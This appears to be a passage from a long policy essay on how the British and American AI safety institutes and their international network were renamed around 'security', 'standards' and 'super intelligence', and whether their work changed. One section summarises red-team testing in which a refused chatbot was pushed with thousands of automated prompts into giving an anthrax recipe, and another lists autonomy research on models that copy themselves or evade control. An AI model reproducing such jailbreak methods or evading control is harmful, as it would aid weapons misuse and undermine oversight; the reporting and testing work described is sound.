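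The centre's last task is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Nextgov described this as a new focus, though the institute had already worked internationally. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had talked in 2024 about working with allied governments to create a level playing field for companies. Under Biden the institute sought common ground with other countries' testers, whereas Lutnick wanted the centre to defend American companies against foreign rules.

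Testing models and promoting standards can support each other. International standards need agreed measurement methods, and a country whose laboratories develop good methods is more likely to see others adopt them. A standards agency can reasonably help its own industry this way, and companies gain if one test satisfies customers in many countries.

Opposition to foreign regulation is harder to combine with testing. If the centre found a serious weakness in an American model, the finding would be good evidence for a foreign government that wanted stricter rules, which the centre is also supposed to resist. Lutnick limited the task to regulation that is "unnecessary", so an official could accept that some foreign regulation is justified. But he did not explain who would decide, or what the centre should do when its own results support a foreign regulator's argument.

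The same problem affects the comparisons with rival systems. The body that ranks American and Chinese models must also secure American dominance in standards, which gives foreign readers reason to be cautious. The rankings may still be right, but outsiders need to see the methods and check them, and none of the six tasks requires the body to allow this.

### The Action Plan and the company agreements

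The White House added to these tasks in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan, Trump's programme for AI policy. NIST counted "seventeen taskings" for the centre in the plan and grouped them under security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. Of these six subjects, only measurement science, the study of how to test AI systems well, was not already in Lutnick's statement.

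In NIST's examples of that work, staff would check whether benchmarks are statistically valid and whether a language model can reliably mark another model's answers, and work out how to state the uncertainty of a result. They would also measure how much AI raises people's productivity in a range of tasks, and collect users' preferences in real workflows. These examples have little to do with attackers, and much of the work resembles the first of the institute's old goals, to advance the science of testing. The six tasks alone make the centre sound more exclusively like a national security office than it became.

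Bias also reappeared, this time as political bias. NIST's plans included "measuring foreign political bias in models", and in the same month as the Action Plan Trump signed an order that, according to the White House, barred the federal government from using models with ideological biases or social agendas. In Britain, Kyle had excluded bias, arguing that scientists should not settle political arguments. The American administration was willing to have officials judge political bias in models but dropped the older concern with discrimination.

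The larger list of tasks raised doubts about capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argued that the plan had put the Commerce Department at the centre of work on standards, export controls and the reliability of advanced systems. It found that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth to do all of this, and proposed a new national laboratory. Although the paper was advocating a new institution, the mismatch between tasks and capacity was real enough for a body that had been so small in 2024.

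NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release and for joint research. It also said the centre had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST had described its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as covering "AI safety research", but in 2026 it used the phrase "national security testing". Expansión quoted Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, as saying that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI and what it means for national security.

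Officials went back to companies and changed existing terms, which is stronger evidence of a changed mandate than the new name. But NIST didn't specify which terms changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the centre gave up the right to test for some risks or only described the same tests differently. The announcement also shows that the centre's access to companies grew from two named developers to five after its name lost the word "safety".

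### The consortium

Later the same month NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on measurement, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had grown from about 200 members in 2024 to about 280. NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is difficult to say what work the renaming interrupted.

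The agency attributed the change to the Action Plan, in which the White House had recommended that the consortium develop measurement science to "promote the development of AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the consortium's purposes now include a system for evaluating AI, wider use of American technology, and investment in science that uses AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

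The consortium has six task groups:

- One group writes tools for checking whether a system meets its design requirements, and "zero drafts" of standards, which are early texts that private standards bodies can develop further.
- One supports a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- One identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- One, on "bias effects" and other limitations of generative AI, works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.
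- One designs standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- One shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

Only the last of these matches the risks that Lutnick named for the centre's evaluations. The toolkit for risks and impacts is broad enough to include harm that involves no attacker, so some of the wider 2024 programme may have continued in the consortium while the centre concentrated on national security. The group on bias effects is weaker evidence of continuity. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities, and NIST said the work would support the use of language models for intelligence analysis. A biased summary may lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about a foreign government, which is a different problem from a system that treats members of the public unfairly.

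### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly follows from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term. The order does not mention the centre, and the centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives neither a date nor an authority for the new name.

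CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name on 12 October, so the change probably fell in the two weeks after the order. Later that month, FedScoop's report on Scale's chemistry test still called the centre "recently renamed".

The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed the order in full. Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. He did not include office names in that list, but an agency would struggle to keep "AI" off its website if one of its offices had "AI" in its title.

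Other agencies interpreted the order the same way. An internal NASA plan that the news site Space.com obtained for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* covers organisations' titles as well as websites and publications. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

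The order explains only part of the new name. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new title also adds "Advancing" and puts "Innovation" before "Standards".

Trump argued in the order that current systems do far more than imitate human intelligence and that the old term no longer reflected their promise. In remarks to reporters he compared "artificial" intelligence to "fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. None of his reasons concerned how the centre tests models. The Hindustan Times interpreted the renaming as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

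The six tasks barely changed. NIST's page for CAISSI repeats Lutnick's list in the same order, with "SI" for "AI" throughout, and keeps the "demonstrable risks", the "unclassified evaluations" and the foreign "adversaries". The only other difference within the tasks is that "NIST staff" replaces the 2025 version's two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards. This looks like an administrative edit, and NIST may have made it before the renaming. Lutnick's closing assurance that the centre would remain within NIST is not on the page, but the page is on NIST's website and the tasks still refer to work with NIST staff.

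Trump kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence under the new term. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including ordinary recommendation programs. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* accordingly treated the immediate change as one of language. The term could still mislead readers about what the centre tests. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so a government centre for it sounds like a body preparing for loss of control.

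The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities he praised in the order. If Trump or Congress adopted one that covered only the most advanced systems, the centre's six tasks would apply to fewer systems without any change to their wording.

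## What other countries and the international network did

Britain and the United States were unusual in renaming their institutes. Japan's institute still had "safety" in its name in July 2026, according to an overview by J-AISI (2026), as did those of Singapore and Canada, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France used "security" slightly earlier than Britain. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), a French testing laboratory and INESIA member, two weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich. The international network that connects these bodies dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

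### The national institutes

If an institute's name determined its work, the institutes that kept "safety" in their names should have wider mandates than those that dropped it. The European Union's AI Office is a useful comparison because its name includes neither "safety" nor "security".

| Body | Organisation | Work and scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Secretariat in the IPA, a state technology agency; 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part | Evaluation methods, standards and guides for industry; scope includes "social impact" | J-AISI |
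| INESIA, France | Joint institute of four public bodies | Evaluation and security, with national security and public trust as its aims | LNE |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Built on the existing Digital Trust Centre | Research, including how to test complete AI systems | Araujo and colleagues; UK AISI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government institute; C$50 million announced in 2024 | Evaluations, and advice on what evaluators should disclose | Araujo and colleagues; UK AISI |
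| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Regulation of the whole AI market, codes of practice, evaluation of general-purpose models | Araujo and colleagues |

South Korea and Australia also belong to the network. India does not, although the members planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit there in early 2026. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain and write that Britain often helped set them up.

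Japan comes closest to the pattern the institutes' names suggest. Its institute lists social impact in its scope, alongside governance, AI systems, content and data. In August 2025, J-AISI (2025) included countermeasures against disinformation in its research on safety standards, together with AI and cybersecurity. A list of Japanese safety projects that J-AISI (2025) compiled the following month includes one on making decisions fairer and another that collects disinformation and misinformation from social media. Kyle had told the British institute not to focus on bias, and Lutnick's tasks for the American centre don't mention bias.

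But an institute can have a subject in scope without testing frontier models for it. The six products that J-AISI highlighted in 2026 are all guides or guidelines, on subjects such as red teaming, data quality and responding to incidents caused by AI systems. Its working group on evaluation draws mainly on private companies and has subgroups for healthcare and robotics. This work is mostly advice that companies can ignore, but it is closer to the products people use than most British testing is, and it may well catch unfair treatment that a test of the underlying model would miss.

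The Japanese institute's organisation explains its breadth better than the word "safety" does. The Cabinet Office leads a council that includes the National Security Secretariat, the police and the Ministry of Defense, but also the ministries responsible for health, agriculture and transport. Those ministries have to deal with faulty medical software or badly designed robots whether or not anyone has attacked them. By contrast, the partners Lutnick named for the American centre came mostly from defence and security.

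France's INESIA has "security" in its name, but its members have wider expertise. They are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; INRIA, which does research in computer science; PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation; and LNE, which has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years. LNE has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language-processing, image-processing and robotics systems. Much of that experience is in testing whether a system works as it should, which matters even when nobody is attacking it. LNE nevertheless puts national security first among INESIA's aims, though the aim of public trust is vague enough to justify almost any kind of test.

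The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the five. It also has an AI safety unit and represents the EU in the network, so it does much of what the institutes do and has legal powers to back it up. In a comparison of the different set-ups, J-AISI points out that one team within the Commission both administers the AI law and promotes the use of AI. The British department that runs AISI has a similar conflict of interest but no comparable powers over the companies.

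Japan also has some legal powers, but they belong to the government rather than its institute. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that a law of May 2025 lets the government investigate providers of AI services and give them guidance, but that this authority is said to be weak. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Japan is therefore planning new legal duties that concern security, although it kept "safety" in its institute's name.

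Having "safety" in an institute's name did not guarantee broad coverage, even before any of the renamings. In October 2024, when the British, American and Japanese institutes all had the word in their names, Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts criticised them for specialising too much and possibly neglecting fairness and bias.

### The international network

The network began with an agreement at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists ten countries and the European Union as parties to the agreement. When the network started work in November 2024, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had joined since Seoul, but Germany and Italy, which were parties to the Seoul agreement, were not members.

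The American government initiated the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to J-AISI. In the network's *Mission Statement*, the founders said they wanted to "drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". They set four priorities, including research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and hoped that countries at every stage of development would share the benefits.

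The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became the coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's statement to Monday 8 December, and the government issued a press release the next day.

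In that release, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed the "re-focus" to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. They also argued that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. These are reasons to work on measurement, but they do not explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name, since it could have done that work under the old one.

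The network may have changed its name partly because the old one no longer fitted its members. By December 2025 at least four of the ten, including the two that had founded the first institutes, did not call themselves safety institutes. American politics probably mattered as well. Lutnick had removed "safety" from the American centre's name six months earlier, and a neutral title made it easier for his officials to stay in the network. They stayed, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the group's first joint findings under the new name. But the British release did not say who had proposed the change, so the American influence is an inference.

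The findings, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026, are mostly about good method. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and state how uncertain the results are. Members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another. None of this favours security over safety, because a test for bias needs clear objectives and honest error estimates as much as a test for cyberattack skills does.

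Members had not settled whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants noted that not every evaluation measures risk, and gave the example of scores on public benchmarks. This open question suggests a bigger change, because in 2024 the founders had described their testing as AI safety work, which tied it to some kind of harm. Under the new name, the network's work could include evaluations with no such connection.

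The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the companies that build the models. The guide covers the choice of benchmarks, how to make results comparable, and capability elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test does not underestimate it. Three members also published papers of their own:

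- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system in conditions like those of real use. The Ada Lovelace Institute had noted the lack of such tests in 2024.
- Canada's argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.
- INESIA advised testers with little time or money to start from the decision that their results will inform, and to run quick tests before deciding where to look more closely.

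Harm returned to the agenda in November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris and the participants signed a declaration on advanced AI. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they committed to setting up a common framework for evaluating models that would build on the network's work. The evaluations are to pay particular attention to loss of control and malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. These priorities are close to those Kyle described in Munich, although the network has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. ABC Color does not mention bias or discrimination among the priorities.

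### Safety and security in translation

The Paris declaration also shows how much a name can depend on translation. The Élysée's English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), both have two nouns in the title. The French version, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has only *sécurité*. French can express the difference, and the opening sentence calls for AI that is both *sûre* and *sécurisée* ("safe" and "secure" in the English text), but the title uses one noun for both. INESIA's French name also has *sécurité*, which is usually translated there as "security" alone. The English name is therefore not good evidence that France chose security over safety.

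Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全* (English title *Not All anquan Is the Same*) that Chinese computer scientists have long translated both "safety" and "security" as *anquan* (安全). Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, opens with the renaming of the British institute because the change is so hard to express in Chinese. "AI safety" and "AI security" usually both become *rengong zhineng anquan*, so a conventional translation of the institute's name would not have changed when it was renamed in February 2025.

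Chinese researchers know that accidents and attacks are different, and context often makes clear which one a writer means. Zhao worries about documents in which both matter. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker can install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this only an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check whether the list of hazards is complete but not ask who might attack the car or how the update system verifies its files.

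He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and places, for security. The strongest objection, as he concedes, is that *anquan* is already fixed in laws, standards and textbooks. He would leave those official titles alone and introduce *anbao* only in new papers, courses and technical documents. For the foreseeable future, foreign readers of a Chinese law or standard on AI *anquan* will have to check which risks it covers to know whether "safety" or "security" is the better translation.

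## The view that only the name changed

When the British institute was renamed in February 2025, Kyle promised that its work would stay the same. Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its "focus from the start has been on security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The American institute changed its name four months later, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI policy, took a similar view. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

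All three men had reasons to stress continuity. Kyle and Hogarth needed to keep their researchers and reassure foreign partners. Carson wanted Congress to give the American centre more resources and authority, which would be easier if both parties saw it as theirs. He also commented in the week of the announcement, so he could judge only the plan. But Hogarth had written the institute's testing plan a year earlier, and most of the evidence on British testing supports him.

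### The British programme before and after

In November 2024, three months before the renaming, the institute's director and chief technology officer listed five subjects of its tests in *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung): cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards, and effects on society. Ten months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave almost the same list: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. Only the last item is really different. It is narrower, because influence on people's opinions and feelings is only one of the effects AI may have on society. The institute also presented its results as a single body of work from two years of testing, more than a year of which came before the new name.

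Ilott and Leung wrote that they concentrated on "the gravest of risks", which also fits Hogarth's account. But they called the work AI safety throughout, and the dangers they wanted to measure included models that resist human control. Hogarth's claim holds only if "security" covers that danger too, as it did in Kyle's letter.

The continuity view has less support if the comparison starts in 2023. The table compares the UK government's original evaluation priorities with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, and the research areas the institute now lists on its website.

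| Priorities in 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 | Areas listed now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Cyber misuse | Cyber misuse | Kept |
| Biological and chemical science, acquisition of weapons | Dual-use science | Not listed, but work continues | Kept |
| Limits of safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomy | Reworded |
| Persuasion, manipulation, psychological effects | Human influence | Human influence | Reworded |
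| Disinformation, effects on democracy and trust | Parts of human influence and societal resilience | Parts of human influence | Reworded, with no heading of its own |
| Biased outputs, systemic discrimination | None | None | Gone |
| Privacy harms | None | None | Gone as a subject of its own |
| None | Control, alignment | Control, alignment | Added |
| None | Criminal misuse | Not listed | Added in 2025 |
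| Effects of AI as it spreads through society, in general terms | Societal resilience | Societal resilience | Reworded and expanded |

The lists are of different kinds, so a subject's absence from one doesn't always mean the institute abandoned it. The 2023 priorities were for early evaluations only, and the government expected them to expand. The current website gives examples of research areas that don't include chemistry or biology, yet UK AISI published two pieces of work on biological AI models on 26 October 2026. In its 2025 agenda, the institute named dual-use science but withheld the details, and said its work was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope. "Gone" in the table therefore means that a subject no longer appears in the public lists.

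Even so, bias and discrimination are missing from both later lists, as Kyle's announcement implied. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle referred to work on them that would continue elsewhere in his department, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance. The omission dated from early 2024, so the renaming confirmed it more than it ended a programme.

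The loss-of-control row shows the most continuity, despite the new wording. The institute's current description of "autonomy" covers AI systems that copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control, much like the 2023 list. It also covers systems that do their own AI research, and in 2023 the government had already suggested tracking whether AI could help build more powerful AI. Control and alignment are additions because they deal with remedies. Control researchers look for ways to contain a system whose goals may be wrong, and alignment researchers try to give it the right goals. The 2023 paper had allowed for research into safer systems, but its evaluation priorities included neither field.

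The criminal misuse team is the clearest exception to Kyle's promise. He created it in the same announcement, and by May 2025 its staff were testing whether models would help with crimes such as embezzlement. The new team changed the institute's work by adding to it.

Societal resilience is a more surprising addition for an institute with "security" in its name. The agenda calls it a new activity for 2025, although the institute had used the phrase by September 2024 and opened a related grant scheme that October. The risks to study include some that require no attacker, such as people relying too much on AI, unreliable answers that endanger someone's health, job losses that threaten economic stability, and AI agents that destabilise markets by interacting with one another.

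That work's place in the mandate is less clear, because the agenda gives two versions of the rule for choosing subjects. In one passage, the institute gives weight to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. In another, it describes its chosen subjects as those that could cause such harm *and* threaten national security. Mass unemployment easily meets the first test, but it meets the second only if ministers treat economic stability as a matter of national security.

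### People and tools

The British institute's leadership also suggests continuity. Hogarth is still chair. Chris Summerfield, whom Hogarth recruited in early 2024 to lead work on societal impacts, is still a research director. Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Henry de Zoete, the director since August 2026, helped to set up the institute, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer, is vice-chair.

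The lower ranks have changed much more, mainly because the institute has grown. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has more than 100 technical staff now, so most of them must have arrived since then. Many joined when the institute already had "security" in its name. They may have different interests from the first recruits, but the staff numbers alone do not show this.

The institute's tools have lasted longer than most of the jobs. It released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024 and has kept building on it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists three later tools, for isolating the models under test, cyber evaluations and experiments on controlling AI agents. Shared software makes it easier to repeat old tests on new models, though a team can also use it to study different questions.

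### The American centre

The American centre is harder to compare, because its published tasks do not show how its staff are divided into teams. The best account of its daily work is Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. Two sources familiar with the centre told the news site that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration created it. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety more than a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from its name.

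This partly supports Carson. Two anonymous sources' reports that testing continues do not show which tests the staff have dropped, and one job title does not show how many people work under it. The renegotiated company agreements also mean that the terms of testing changed in some way.

Joint work with Britain provides a small outside test of this view. The American and British institutes published two joint tests in late 2024. In July 2026, under their new names, they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and compared it with leading American models. The partnership survived both renamings, but the choice of subject matches Lutnick's new instruction to assess foreign systems. Three tests are too few to establish a trend, but they show how an office can keep its partners and methods while taking up a new question.

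### Projects, scope and orders

Saying that only the name changed implies that the staff kept the same projects, that the government still permitted the same range of work, and that the same people gave the orders. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a minister might rule pesticides out of the remit of a food laboratory that tests for bacteria and has never tested for pesticides. The staff's work would stay the same, and the change would become apparent only when someone proposed a pesticide test and the director had to refuse.

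In Britain, most existing projects seem to have continued, but the institute's permitted scope now included crimes such as fraud and no longer included bias. Officials have since described this as a real change. A government spokesperson told SC UK that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear". Beaumont, its director in late 2025, wrote that it had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". A more focused remit must leave something out, though a clearer one might just be the old remit better explained. Beaumont had joined only that September, so he was describing the mandate he took over rather than what had happened in February.

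The renaming did not itself change who oversaw the British institute, since Kyle was the responsible minister before and after it. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle and that Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken over from Ilott. The news site said Beaumont's appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. His background fits that reading, but he left for GCHQ after less than a year, and during his time the institute published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which was not a narrow intelligence project.

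A larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the technology department on his first day as Prime Minister. A Cabinet Office fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office also took charge of spreading AI through the civil service, so it inherited the technology department's conflict between promoting AI and testing it. The fact sheet does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance programme, the two places to which Kyle had assigned work on bias.

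None of this followed from the word "security". Ministers set the institute's remit, so a new minister or director can redirect it without renaming it again. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have made such changes harder. Reorganisation can also affect projects by driving people away. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

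In the United States, by contrast, the people in charge changed first, in January 2025, and they then changed the institute's permitted scope and name. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, resigned after Trump took office, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Political control over the centre had increased, even if its engineers were running the same kinds of tests. Congress has not written the centre's tasks into law, so the administration can rewrite them, as Lutnick did.

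A change of scope also takes time to show in the work. Researchers finish their current projects before choosing new ones from what the mandate allows, so a comparison made a few months after a renaming will favour the view that only the name changed. Evidence from 2026 should count for more than evidence from 2025, although other things had also changed by then.

### What would settle whether the work changed

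UK AISI's list of blog posts allows a rough count of publications by topic, which is a first step in testing whether only the name changed. The list has 25 posts from before the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. No title or summary in either group mentions bias or discrimination. The institute filed one earlier post and four later ones under "human influence", about one in twenty in each period.

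| Period | Posts | Posts with "cyber" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 0 |
| Rest of 2025 | 31 | 0 |
| January to late October 2026 | 41 | 10 |

The rise in posts about cyber capabilities came a year after the name change, and advances in the models explain that timing better than a turn to security does. The institute had tested models' cyber skills since at least spring 2024, and it had much more to report in 2026 because several new models could carry out attacks that earlier ones could not. The new name may still have encouraged the work.

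Blog posts are also a poor measure of effort. One may describe a year's work and another a new partnership, and the institute does not publish everything it does. Spending and staff time by topic, for each year from 2023, would be much better evidence. The institute's website gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than £15 million in grants, but does not break the budget down by research area. Analysts would need to compare shares rather than totals, because a growing institute can spend more on a subject even as that subject becomes a smaller part of its work. They would also need the 2024 figures to separate the effect of the renaming from the shift that had already begun.

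One grant scheme could provide a more direct test. The institute invited applications for research on wider social risks in October 2024, when bias was still an acceptable subject, and announced 20 awards in April 2025, seven weeks after Kyle excluded it. If expert reviewers rated applications on bias highly but those applications were rejected at the final decision, the new mandate probably stopped work that would otherwise have gone ahead. If such projects were funded at the usual rate, Kyle's promise was true of the grants as well as the tests.

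For the American centre, the equivalent evidence would be the old and new company agreements and a list of the tests its staff ran on each model before and after June 2025. The most useful item would be a record of any test that staff proposed and their superiors refused.

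## The argument for a security mandate

Even if most of the institutes' projects continued, both governments narrowed the institutes' mandates. The case for a security mandate combines four claims. The first is that only states hold the secret knowledge needed to test AI models for weapons risks. The second is that a small expert body does better by focusing on a few grave risks than by trying to cover every harm. The third is that unelected scientists should not rule on bias or speech. The fourth is that a security purpose helps a testing body survive changes of government and brings it money, access and influence. This last prediction has held up much better in Britain than in the United States.

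### Secret knowledge

If a chatbot gives a tester a recipe for a biological weapon, anyone can see that its safeguards have failed, but few people can tell whether the recipe would work. Many of these experts work for governments and cannot publish what they know, but a government can have them test the model themselves. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the British institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies.

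The newspaper also reported that four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Secret knowledge helps only at the end, when someone has to check the recipe. Getting past the refusals takes skill with software, which people outside government also have. Academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from a model.

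Tests of hacking ability depend even less on state secrets. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. A tester can score an exercise like this by checking how far the model gets.

Private evaluators could therefore do much of the work. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have promoted independent evaluation firms, but AI companies can limit those firms' access or decline their evaluations. Government testers also depend on the companies' consent, and the British institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models.

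The claim about secret knowledge is strong for chemical and biological weapons, and it justifies a state tester with security-cleared staff. It does not explain why that tester should avoid other subjects. The American government has shown that the secrets can also stay with other agencies. Lutnick limited the centre to unclassified evaluations, and those agencies can run the classified ones.

### A few grave risks

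The second claim is that qualified staff are scarce. Apart from senior leaders, the British institute's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. On those terms, the institute cannot easily hire another team for every new subject. A researcher who spends a month on one kind of harm also has less time to learn how a particular developer's safeguards work, and that experience seems to help. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Narayan, then the junior minister responsible for the institute, told Parliament in March 2026 that its testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

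A comparison with the American centre complicates the evidence. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 model and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. They list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, even though the American centre has the narrower list of risks. The centre may have reported flaws privately, so the documents are an incomplete record, but they provide no evidence that a narrower list of risks can make up for a shortage of money and people.

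Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept the point about scarcity but draw a different conclusion. They warn that the British institute must not overstretch its technical staff, "its most critical asset", and should avoid becoming a research funder (it already funds some outside research) or leading the use of AI in public services. But they want it to support British assurance firms, which check AI systems for customers. They concede that this would go beyond the remit of a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They would judge a new subject by whether the institute can do something that others can't.

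That is a reasonable test, but it differs from asking whether a subject concerns security. Scarcity is a good reason to keep the list of subjects short, but it is not a basis for choosing them. A government could rank subjects by how severe the harm would be, by how few other organisations can study it, or by whether a hostile person is involved, and each rule would produce a different list. Ministers have not applied the hostile-person rule strictly. Kyle added fraud in 2025, which is a security matter in his sense but is rarely catastrophic, and the institute still studies societal resilience.

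### Scientists and political disputes

Kyle argues that unelected scientists should not decide what counts as bias. This is a weak reason to stop them from measuring it. The argument is stronger on practical grounds, because politicians who suspect an institute of policing opinion may stop believing its findings about weapons or close the institute.

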